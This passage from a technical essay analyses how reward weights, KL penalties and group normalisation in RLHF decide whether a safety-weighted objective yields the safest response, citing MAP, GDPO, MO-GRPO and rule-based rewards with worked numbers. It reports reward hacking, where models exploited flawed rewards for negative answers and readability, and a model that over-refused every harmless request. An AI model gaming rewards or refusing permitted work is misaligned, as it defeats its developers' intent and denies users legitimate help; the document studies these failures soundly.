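The individual gain is H(y) − H(y*), the ethical gap is S(y*) − S(y), and the reference odds are the odds of y against y* before training. Without the term in β, this is the threshold formula from the ethical MDP. That term accounts for the additional weight needed to overcome the penalty.

For the regimented response against the ethical one, the gain is 1.68 and the gap is 2.4. If β = 1 and the reference policy makes both responses equally likely, keeping the odds of the regimented response to 1% requires a weight of (1.68 + 4.61) / 2.4, or about 2.6. Keeping them to one in a million requires a weight of about 6.5. The unethical response again requires smaller weights, 0.70 and 1.44 respectively.

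Because the weight grows logarithmically, each hundredfold reduction in the odds adds the same amount to it, about 1.9 in this example. For the disc in the last section, reducing the ethical shortfall by a factor of a hundred took ten times the weight. The KL penalty removes the exact threshold, as the curved boundary did, but getting close to fully ethical behaviour takes much less additional weight.

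The required weight also depends on the logarithm of the reference model's odds. If the reference model were a thousand times as likely to give the regimented response as the ethical one, the weight for 1% odds would rise from 2.6 to 5.5. The ratio can be far more extreme for whole responses because it multiplies the ratios for many tokens. If the logarithm of the reference odds were 100, overcoming it would take 100β reward points. That is 0.1 points at the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, and 5 points at a β of 0.05.

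The smaller the ethical gap, the more extra weight is needed. In the earlier example of the flat refusal and the useful answer, the threshold weight was 300. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, keeping the odds of the useful answer down to 1% requires a weight of about 323.

The closest published result concerns a different problem, the loss of variety in solution strategies when models learn reasoning from checkable rewards. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that, for any small ε, the optimal policy puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on one best strategy once that strategy's lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds a finite threshold that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. They regard this as a failure because the KL penalty was supposed to preserve variety. For a developer who wants to suppress harmful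 responses, the same theorem is reassuring, provided that the safest response also has the highest reward.

### What happens as the penalty shrinks

The term in β vanishes as β goes to zero, and the old threshold of 0.7 returns. The table shows how quickly this happens in the example with a uniform reference.

| β | Ethical response at w = 0.71 | Weight for odds of 1% | Weight for odds of one in a million |
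|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 2.62 | 6.46 |
| 0.1 | 56.0% | 0.89 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 0.702 | 0.706 |

At β = 0.001, a weight of 0.71 meets even the strictest of these targets, so the two literatures nearly agree for this game. But the reward scale matters as much as β, so dividing both scores by 1,000 would bring back the 50% in the first row.

At a weight of exactly 0.7 the two best responses tie, and shrinking β has no effect on their odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two responses have equal rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. It also reports that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at a coefficient such as 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single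 solution. Lowering the penalty therefore restores the preference for the higher score but does not settle a tie in favour of safety.

### Why the total scale of the weights matters

Without a KL penalty, only the ratio of the weights matters, so a developer can safely divide 1 and w by 1 + w to make them sum to one. With the penalty, dividing the weights but not β changes the policy, because it makes the penalty 1 + w times as strong relative to the rewards.

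The weights 1 and 2.62 held the odds of the regimented response to 1% at β = 1. Normalised to sum to 1, they become 0.276 and 0.724. If β stays at 1, the odds rise to 28%. To get the original policy back, the developer must also reduce β to 0.276.

Requiring the weights to sum to one limits how safe the model can be. Even with all the weight on the ethical reward and none on the agent's own goal, the regimented response still has odds of e^(−2.4), or about 9%, at β = 1. No normalised weight can therefore reach the 1% target in this example. The unnormalised weight of 2.62 reaches it while still counting helpfulness in full.

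The policy depends on the two ratios 1/β and w/β, but a normalised weight fixes only their proportion, not their size. *MAP* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by using such ratios directly and leaving their sum free. Comparing published harmlessness weights therefore also requires β and the scale of the rewards, because a weight of 0.9 in one experiment may influence the policy less than a weight of 0.5 in another.

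### How the policy moves as the weight changes

In an unpenalised finite MDP, the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps to another. With a KL penalty, it changes continuously as the weights change. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyses this continuous change and proposes a way to choose weights that accounts for it.

Jiang and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Expected rewards are linear in these shares, and the KL term adds curvature. When every state gets enough visits, the penalised problem, written as minimising negative rewards, is strongly convex in the occupancy measure. This means that the objective is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate everywhere, so each weight has a single optimum, which moves continuously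 as the weight changes. The optimum is also interior, so every action in every state keeps a positive share. This extends the conclusion about the three responses to whole decision processes.

Each of these solutions is Pareto optimal for a modified pair of objectives that both include the KL penalty. Such a policy can still lie inside the polygon of unpenalized rewards, as it did in the civility example.

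The speed of the movement is uneven. For a single prompt, with weight a on one reward and 1 − a on the other, the solution moves along the front at speed

(1/β) √(a² + (1 − a)²) Var(R1 − R2),

where the variance is over responses from the current optimal policy. The solution moves fast while the policy is still divided between responses with very different trade-offs, and slows down as it settles on one. In the civility example with β = 1 and normalised weights, the speed is about 38 when the ethical reward has a weight of 0.2, 4.2 at a weight of 0.5, and 1.3 at a weight of 1. A developer who tried evenly spaced weights would see most of the change at the low end and might conclude, wrongly, that the policy had reached a corner.

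SURF corrects for this by measuring the distances between neighbouring solutions, choosing new weights that should space them evenly, and continuing training from the previous solutions. Jiang and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. With β = 1.5 and evenly spaced weights, the longest step along the front was about 17 times the shortest. SURF reduced the ratio to 1.45. Across the 1,001 weights they checked in the same environment, every state received a positive share of the visits, but the smallest share was only about one in a hundred million.

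They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarise Reddit posts, with β set to 0.05. One reward model scored the summary's quality and another its faithfulness to the post. With each method, they trained six versions of the model at different reward weights. The measures below are the area that the solutions dominate, the relative spread of the distances between neighbouring solutions, and the ratio of the longest of these distances to the shortest.

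| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Coefficient of variation (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Longest gap / shortest gap (lower is better) | 5.89 | 2.93 |

Equal changes in weight evidently had unequal effects on this model. The last figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.35 for SURF, because each estimate came from a batch of only 64 prompts. Scoring the same models without the KL penalty gave very similar results. The experiment supports the account of uneven movement, at least for a small model and two fairly mild objectives. A sample of a few hundred summaries can't confirm that every response keeps a positive probability.

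### Training with little or no penalty

The simplest way to get the theorem back would be to set β to zero. The objective then contains only the weighted rewards, and the elimination proof applies again if the set of responses is finite. *Beyond the Last Loop* states explicitly that the set is finite in its setting, because a limit of 16,384 tokens and a finite vocabulary allow only finitely many responses, though an enormous number.

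Whether developers can safely drop the KL penalty depends on the reward. A harmlessness score is a learned reward, and the penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Tasks with checkable answers carry less of that risk, and some training recipes for them now omit the penalty.

Removing the penalty has had mixed results. *AGPO* (2026) compared coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% respectively, so zero was slightly better, but performance without a penalty declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, found a similar problem with Gemma 4 E4B. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within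 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A penalty of 0.005 that fell to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80 kept the model exploring for longer.

Falling entropy does not show that a policy has reached a corner, because a policy can also become nearly deterministic around a mediocre response if it stops sampling better ones. Huang and colleagues observed sudden drops in accuracy after long periods of apparent success, in recipes with and without a KL penalty. None of these experiments used a harmlessness reward, so they are evidence about how unpenalised training behaves in general, and only indirectly about safety.

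Even when nothing goes wrong, a finite training run need not reach the corner. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealised learning dynamics with no penalty, the logarithm of the odds between any two outcomes changes linearly. Suppose that it changes at a rate equal to their difference in reward, as in the simplest dynamics of this type. After training for time T from a starting policy π0, the probability of response y is then proportional to

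π0(y) exp(T R(y)).

This is the optimal KL-penalised policy with β = 1/T and the starting model as the reference. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty, and the logarithmic rule applies with 1/T in place of β. A weight barely above the threshold is sufficient in theory, but training with it is very slow. In the civility example, reducing the odds of the regimented response to 1% takes a T of about 192 at a weight of 0.71, but only 1 at a weight of 2.62.

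Another option is to change the penalty instead of removing it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. It proves that the ordinary penalty prevents the optimal policy from always being correct whenever the reference model is imperfect, the same effect as in the civility example. Its alternative, CoKL, compares the model with the reference only within correct responses. Moving probability from incorrect to correct responses then incurs no penalty, and every optimal policy is always correct.

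The idea also works for safety, although the paper doesn't apply it there. Suppose a classifier labels each response safe or unsafe, the ethical reward is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and the penalty applies only to the model's distribution over safe responses. Each unit of probability moved from an unsafe response to the safe ones gains w and loses at most the difference between the highest helpfulness score of an unsafe response and the lowest of a safe one. Any weight above that difference puts all the probability on safe responses, which restores a finite threshold. The penalty still spreads the model over the safe responses, so it may not choose the most helpful one. The penalty also no longer keeps the model close to its reference on unsafe responses, and it still keeps some probability on harmful responses that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

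## Very large response spaces and imperfect training

### Finite, but far too many to list

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000^100, or about 10^450, different responses of 100 tokens. A computer scoring a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10^26 by now. Most of the possible responses are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10^100 responses.

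These numbers are finite, so a sufficient weight still exists if there is no KL penalty, but finding it can be hard. The threshold is the largest ratio of helpfulness gained to harmlessness lost, and a larger set of responses can contain more near-ties in harmlessness, which could raise the threshold.

The threshold grows when the gaps in harmlessness shrink faster than the gains in helpfulness, as they did on the disc. A small gap alone does not raise it. For example, moving a comma might lower harmlessness by a millionth of a point and raise helpfulness by the same amount, so the ratio of gain to gap is only 1.

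Computer arithmetic limits the ratio, but the limit isn't useful. If the scores are 32-bit floating-point numbers, two different scores just below 3 are at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so with a helpfulness gain of 3 the ratio can reach about 12.6 million. With a harmlessness weight that large, the harmlessness term is about 38 million. 32-bit numbers of that size are 4 apart, so rounding can wipe out the helpfulness difference.

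### What exact computation costs

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how far their 2023 algorithm scales. They used WalkRoom, a generator of artificial grid worlds with one dimension per objective, in which each move along a dimension costs the agent something on that objective. They tried 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, with ten runs each, on a 12-core machine. Half of the combinations took at most ten seconds, and 13 took more than ten hours. With seven cells per dimension, the times were as follows:

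| Objectives | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but the running time grows faster, by factors of 8, then 14, then 25. Computing the convex hull takes nearly all of that time. Once the hull is known, finding the ethical policy and the weights takes about a hundredth of a second.

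RLHF often has only two rewards, so the number of responses is a bigger obstacle than the number of values. With one prompt and known scores, a single pass through the responses would give the threshold, with no need to compute a hull. But that pass would have to cover 10^450 responses, and every other prompt would need its own pass of the same size.

### Fitting weights on a sample

Since nobody can check every response, developers can choose weights that work on examples. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method from OpenAI. The team wrote simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is the score from a helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and a few features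 built from them.

To fit the weights, the team took about 6,700 prompts and generated four responses to each. For a request that the model should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The fit minimises the average of

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

over pairs of responses to the same prompt, where R is the total reward. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better response leads by at least 1. There are only about 20 weights for each type of prompt, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

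This procedure is closely related to the ethical weight. Suppose there is a single safety feature S with weight w, and that the better response of each pair has the higher S. Rearranging the condition for zero loss gives

w ≥ [1 + H(worse) − H(better)] / [S(better) − S(worse)].

This is the threshold formula with a safety margin of 1, except that the maximum is taken over the sampled pairs rather than all responses.

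In the Public Civility Game, leaving a policy out of the sample can make the learned weight too low. With all three policies in the sample, zero loss requires a weight of about 1.12, which is above the threshold of 0.7. Without the regimented policy, which ignores the bin, a weight of 0.41 is enough to rank the ethical policy above the unethical one with the full margin, so the loss is already zero. But at 0.41 the regimented policy has the highest total of the three, and an agent that finds it will choose it.

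Adding more examples of the same kind may not help, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, including kinds that nobody thought to include in the sample. Mu and colleagues encountered such a gap when they trained a comparison model with a reward based on human safety rankings. After the first training run, the model refused every harmless request in their evaluation, because the rankings contained too few examples of bad refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing a harmless request is wrong.

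After they had repaired the human data, a human evaluation gave these results for their largest models:

| Training reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The fitted weights achieved a good balance, but about 3% of responses were still unsafe. The weights may not have caused all of these, because the grader was about 94% accurate on labelled examples and the training run was imperfect.

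### A bound for imperfect training

The existence theorem doesn't cover a policy that only comes close to the optimum, but such a policy has a weaker guarantee. That guarantee follows from the definition of the threshold, although it isn't a published result about language models.

Let w* be the threshold, π* the ethical-optimal policy and π the policy that training produces. Write d for the ethical shortfall of π, meaning the ethical value of π* minus that of π. At weight w*, no policy has a higher total than π*, so π can gain at most w*d on the individual objective. At a larger weight w, the ethical shortfall costs π a total of wd. The lead of π* is therefore at least wd − w*d. If training ends within η of the best possible total, this lead is at most η, and so

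d ≤ η / (w − w*).

The individual value of π is also at most η below that of π*, so a policy close to the optimum is nearly ethical-optimal in both respects.

In the civility game w* is 0.7. Suppose η = 0.01. The ethical shortfall can be as large as 0.01/0.01 = 1 with a weight of 0.71, but at most 0.01/2 = 0.005 with a weight of 2.7. Both limits are attainable. At 0.71 the regimented policy scores only 0.024 less in total than the ethical one, so an agent that ignores the bin 42% of the time loses 0.01. At 2.7 the difference is 4.8, and the same loss corresponds to ignoring the bin only 0.2% of the time. Both weights are sufficient under the theorem, but with imperfect training the worst-case shortfall is 200 times as large at 0.71 as at 2.7.

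The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, but w* does, and for a language model w* is unknown. A cruder bound avoids it. If no policy can be more than G points more helpful than π*, then

d ≤ (G + η) / w.

This version also holds with the KL penalty. Moving all the probability onto the safest response y* incurs a penalty of β ln(1/πref(y*)), and adding this penalty to the numerator gives a valid bound for each prompt. If helpfulness scores span 10 points, η is 1, β is 0.05 and the logarithm is 100, a weight of 100 keeps the expected harmlessness within (10 + 5 + 1)/100 = 0.16 points of the maximum. A developer can estimate most of these quantities, but η is difficult to measure because that requires knowing the best possible total.

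### Why the shortfall can grow with the weight

Both bounds support using a very large weight only if η doesn't rise with the weight, and there are good reasons to expect η to rise.

One reason is that a higher weight can make mistakes count for more without making them rarer. Suppose the civility agent ignores the bin 1% of the time, whatever the weight. Its ethical shortfall is always 0.024, but η, which is measured on the weighted total, rises from 0.00024 at a weight of 0.71 to 0.048 at 2.7.

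A large weight can also disturb training. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement from sampled responses, and multiplying one score by 100 also multiplies its sampling noise by 100. If the algorithm limits the size of each update, as most do, the helpfulness signal may be too small to make a noticeable difference.

Some direct evidence suggests that uneven weights can make training difficult. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes training with separate rewards for avoiding malicious content, for consistency and for usefulness. Ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training noticeably unstable and led to worse final scores, while equal weights gave the best safety results on two benchmarks of harmful requests. But those two ratios put the extra weight on consistency or usefulness, so they don't test a large weight on harmlessness.

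### How group-based training changes the weights

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm converts each total score R into an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Responses with positive advantages become more likely. The division keeps updates at a similar size from prompt to prompt, but it can also hide how much the weights matter. *GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than a response that earns one.

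This can reverse the preference that the weights express. Suppose that one way of answering always earns an easy reward with weight 0.1, and a second earns a hard reward with weight 0.9 on 30% of attempts. The second has the higher expected total, 0.27 against 0.1. But in a group with one response of each kind, the second wins 30% of the time and loses 70%. The division makes wins and losses the same size, so the second way's average advantage is −0.28, and training moves the model towards the easy reward. Any smaller positive weight on the easy reward would give the same result.

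Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a hard prompt often produces a group with no correct answers, so the easy reward determines all the advantages, however small its weight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The model learned to give negative answers nearly every time, and its accuracy on held-out problems was 2–3%, compared with 31% for a model trained on correctness alone.

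These figures allow a rough estimate of η. The collapsed model has a weighted total of about 0.12, compared with about 0.28 for the model trained only on correctness. The weight on correctness was therefore high enough to make honest problem-solving the better policy, but training still ended at least 0.16 below the best total. The same weights caused no such collapse in the larger Qwen3-4B, so testing them only on that model would have missed the problem. With these weights, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it achieved when trained on correctness alone.

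Differences in the spread of the rewards' scores also affect training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second.

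They saw the consequences in translation from English to Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases. After GRPO, it failed in 68.7%, because text in other languages scored well on readability. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them up, and it reduced the failure rate to 5.6%. A direct penalty for non-Chinese output reduced the rate under ordinary GRPO to 1.2%, so repairing the faulty reward helped more than rescaling the rewards.

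### What separate normalisation does to an ethical weight

*GDPO* also standardises each reward separately, and it applies the weights afterwards. For a given group, the relative credit for two responses is then the same as if the original scores had been combined with a weight of

w × σH / σS,

where σH and σS are the standard deviations of helpfulness and harmlessness in that group. The effective weight therefore varies between prompts and changes as the model learns.

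Suppose a large group in the civility game contains the three behaviours in equal numbers. The standard deviations are 1.67 for the individual value and 5.37 for the ethical value, so a nominal weight of 1 has an effective value of 0.31. That is below the threshold of 0.7, so the regimented behaviour gets the most credit. The designer would need a nominal weight above 2.25 to favour the ethical behaviour in this group.

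If the group contains only two kinds of response, one safer and the other more helpful, the ratio σH/σS equals the helpfulness gain divided by the harmlessness gap, which is the threshold for that pair. Any nominal weight above 1 therefore favours the safer response, and any below 1 favours the more helpful one, whatever the sizes of the two differences. For the flat refusal and the useful answer that differed by 0.01 in harmlessness, a weight of 1.01 is now enough to favour the refusal, where previously the weight had to exceed 300.

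Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their equal coefficients could be a problem when priorities are unequal, for instance between safety and style. They also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and keeping them fixed. This prevented the failure about as well as normalising every group. Fixed scales are preferable when a weight needs a stable meaning, because they amount to a single change of units.

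Another option is to leave the combined score alone and change only its divisor. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bases the divisor on the correlations between the rewards, not on their scales. All responses in a group share the same divisor, so their relative credit still follows the chosen weights. On a programming benchmark with seven weighted rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO passed all tests on 24.1% of problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. Respecting the weights evidently need not hurt performance, at least when most of the rewards tend to increase together.

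Even with separate normalisation, changing the nominal weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct mathematics and for responses under 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a set of competition problems, by less than half a percentage point. With GDPO, the change was at most 1.3 points. A clear increase appeared only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness. A range of weights would also give the same result at a corner of the value set, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

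### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights as the model learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. When a training step extends the best trade-offs found so far, the first method multiplies the weighted total by a larger factor in the next step. All responses in that step receive the same factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes. Standard GRPO would also cancel the factor when it divides by the standard deviation.

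The second method does change the ratio. It gives more weight to a reward whose gradient is large and aligned with those of the other rewards. Lu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, starting from equal weights. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, average accuracy was 83.6%, level with the best of three fixed weightings, and responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for the fixed weightings.

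This rule is risky for an ethical weight. Conciseness lost weight because the model learned it quickly. If a model quickly learns to refuse the obviously harmful requests in its training data, the harmlessness gradient will shrink, and the rule may move weight to helpfulness when only the difficult cases remain. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough. This prevents a weight from falling to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the ethical weight stays above w*.

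Changing the weights doesn't remove the need for good optimisation either. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that varying the weights can eventually reach every trade-off that is optimal for some weighted sum. But the proof assumes that training approximately maximises each weighted sum along the way, which is the premise in doubt.

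### Making one reward conditional on another

A developer can also enforce the priority by making the secondary reward conditional on the primary objective, instead of relying on the weight. Liu and colleagues rewarded short responses only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then had a steady effect, which it had not had before. Li, Woo and colleagues used a similar condition in the experiment with negative answers, and Qwen3-1.7B then solved 49.4% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 4.0% for the weighted sum. In a simplified model with two rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the conditional reward leads to the primary objective for any positive weight on the secondary one.

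The same idea would suit harmlessness. Suppose the reward for a response is its helpfulness score, shifted so that it is always positive, if a classifier labels the response safe, and zero otherwise. Every response labelled safe then scores higher than every response labelled unsafe, so without a KL penalty every optimal policy gives only responses labelled safe whenever such a response exists. The number of responses no longer matters, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the smallest gap between them. However, the guarantee still relies on the classifier, and a policy that falls short of the optimum can still produce unsafe responses.

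## Whether a weighted sum can reach every trade-off

The ethical-weight theorem covers only the ethical-optimal point. Most developers want a model less extreme than the safest possible one, so they also need to know whether some weights produce the balance they have in mind.

Recent papers seem to disagree about whether a weighted sum can reach every trade-off. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a linear sum cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of this front. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) mention the same limit in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and Paxton (2026) describes the fronts in multi-objective RLHF as non-convex in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions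 to Artificial Intelligence*. But Wang and colleagues, who developed MAP, prove that linear combinations of rewards are enough to reach the whole front.

Both claims can be true because they are about different sets of policies. Wang and colleagues allow every probability distribution over responses. The objection applies when the policies are restricted, for example to deterministic ones or to those that a particular network can represent.

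### How randomising fills the gaps

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose that a model can respond to a prompt in three ways, with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

- Refusal: (0, 10)
- Partial answer: (4, 4)
- Full answer: (10, 0)

With a weight of a on helpfulness and 1 − a on harmlessness, the refusal scores 10(1 − a), the partial answer 4 and the full answer 10a. For any a, the refusal or the full answer scores at least 5, so no weight selects the partial answer. But if the model must always give the same response, the partial answer is on the Pareto front, because each alternative is worse on one objective.

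A model that refuses or answers in full with equal probability averages (5, 5), which is better than the partial answer's (4, 4) on both objectives, so (4, 4) is no longer on the front. More generally, a policy that follows π1 with probability p and π2 otherwise has the value vector pV(π1) + (1 − p)V(π2). In a process with many steps, the agent makes this random choice once, at the start. Varying p gives every point on the line segment between V(π1) and V(π2), so the value set of all randomising policies is convex. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum.

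Maximising a weighted sum may still not produce the intended point. Without a KL penalty, equal weights give the refusal, the full answer and every mixture of the two the same total. A developer who wants the most helpful policy with an average harmlessness of at least 3 wants (7, 3). Equal weights make that point optimal, but they do the same for every other point on the line, so training with them could end at any of these points. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) warns against solving a constrained problem by fixing the multiplier in advance, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy".

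A KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time, β is 1 and both weights are 1, the optimal policy averages (4.94, 4.94). Doubling both weights raises this to (4.99, 4.99). Other balances require unequal weights, but the difference between the weights can be tiny. At β = 0.1, equal weights give a policy very close to (5, 5), while raising the helpfulness weight from 1 to 1.0085 gives one very close to (7, 3). At β = 0.001, the same shift requires raising that weight by less than 0.0001. Suitable weights exist, but a developer is unlikely to find them by trying round numbers.

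### Setting targets instead of weights

MAP avoids this search by having the developer choose the result. The developer sets a target level ci for each reward ri, and MAP looks for the policy closest to the reference model that meets all the targets:

minimise KL(π ‖ πref) subject to E[ri(x, y)] ≥ ci for every i.

The solution has the familiar exponential form, with π(y) proportional to πref(y) exp(λ · r(x, y)). Each multiplier λi is zero or positive and plays the role of a weight divided by β. To find the multipliers, Wang and colleagues maximise the dual function

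g(λ) = λ · c − log Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E[exp(λ · r(x, y))]

and the average is over responses from the reference model. The slope of g in the direction of λi is the target ci minus the average of ri under the current multipliers. Climbing the slope therefore adjusts the multipliers in the usual Lagrangian way. The function is concave, so this simple procedure cannot get stuck at a false peak.

In the example with three responses, the reference model has an average harmlessness of 4.67, and a target of 7 gives a multiplier of about 0.141. The resulting policy averages about 2.5 on helpfulness, although a mixture of 70% refusals and 30% full answers would reach 3 with the same harmlessness. MAP produces the less helpful policy because it minimises the distance from the reference model rather than maximising helpfulness. A developer who wants more helpfulness has to set a target for it too.

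Wang and colleagues say that the multipliers are unique as long as the rewards are not constant, but this condition is slightly too weak. If two rewards are identical, only the sum of their multipliers matters. Uniqueness requires that no weighted combination of the rewards is constant.

In practice, MAP estimates Z from about 2,000 responses by the reference model. It scores them once and can reuse the scores for any set of targets. If the multipliers keep growing instead of converging, MAP reports that the targets are infeasible. On a finite sample, this amounts to checking whether any reweighting of the responses would meet all the targets at once.

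The published formula has a flaw when there are many prompts, because it averages over prompts before taking the logarithm. Suppose half of the prompts always lead to a score of 0 and the other half to a score of 1, whatever the model does. The average is then 0.5 for every policy. But the formula accepts a target of 0.8, with a multiplier of 1.39, because it implicitly gives more weight to the prompts that score 1, even though training cannot change which prompts users send. Taking the logarithm of Z for each prompt before averaging corrects this, and the procedure then rejects the target.

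### What the theorem about MAP proves

Wang and colleagues state in one theorem that weighted sums lead to exactly the same set of average value levels as arbitrary reward functions. This is too strong if taken literally. A reward that favours only the partial answer can push the averages close to (4, 4). Non-negative weights on helpfulness and harmlessness cannot, since even the reference model averages (4.67, 4.67).

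The argument behind the theorem does prove the part that matters, which is that no reward function, however complicated, can achieve average reward levels that a weighted sum cannot match or beat. If the targets are the average levels of a policy that some reward function produces, MAP returns a policy that does at least as well on every reward and is no further from the reference model. As the weights grow, the weighted policies also come arbitrarily close to every point on the front of the unpenalised rewards.

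*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a developer who maximises one reward, minus a KL penalty, subject to minimum levels of others. If some policy exceeds all the minimum levels, the right multipliers turn the constrained problem into an ordinary weighted one with the same solution, though arbitrary multipliers may not.

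### How MAP performed

Wang and colleagues tested MAP on OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B-chat, using prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Two small GPT-2 models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The team applied the multipliers either by fine-tuning the model or by using a decoding method. In the decoding method, the original model wrote 16 candidate responses and one was picked at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen.

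Randomly chosen weights made OPT-1.3B both more helpful and more harmless than it was originally in 21% of cases with decoding and 35% with fine-tuning. Weights chosen by MAP did so in 55% of cases with decoding and 52% with fine-tuning. The percentages are rough, since MAP supplied only 20 sets of weights.

MAP's advantage is clear, but its success rate should have been 100%, because every target was above the original model's level on both rewards and the feasibility check had accepted all of them. The practical procedure therefore fell short of the theorem, as it did in another experiment, which used Llama2-7B-chat and decoding. With a target at the 80th percentile for helpfulness alone, the model scored −0.39 on helpfulness. With 80th-percentile targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together, it scored −0.93, although the helpfulness target was the same and its multiplier was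 positive, which in theory means that the model meets the target exactly. Sixteen candidates may be too few to include a response that is good in all three respects, and averaging over prompts may also have contributed.

Fine-tuning and decoding should produce the same distribution, because they use the same multipliers. In OPT-1.3B they did not:

| OPT-1.3B | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
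|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 |
| 60th-percentile targets, decoding | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 |
| 60th-percentile targets, fine-tuning | 2.47 | −2.26 | 0.50 |
| 70th-percentile targets, decoding | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 |
| 70th-percentile targets, fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 |

Decoding improved all three values, but fine-tuning made the model much less helpful. Wang and colleagues note that the model's architecture restricts the distributions that fine-tuning can reach. Fine-tuning also lasted only one pass through the data, so poor optimisation could explain the drop in helpfulness equally well. They lacked the memory to fine-tune the larger model, Llama2-7B-chat, so they could not compare the two methods on it.

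### When the model cannot represent every policy

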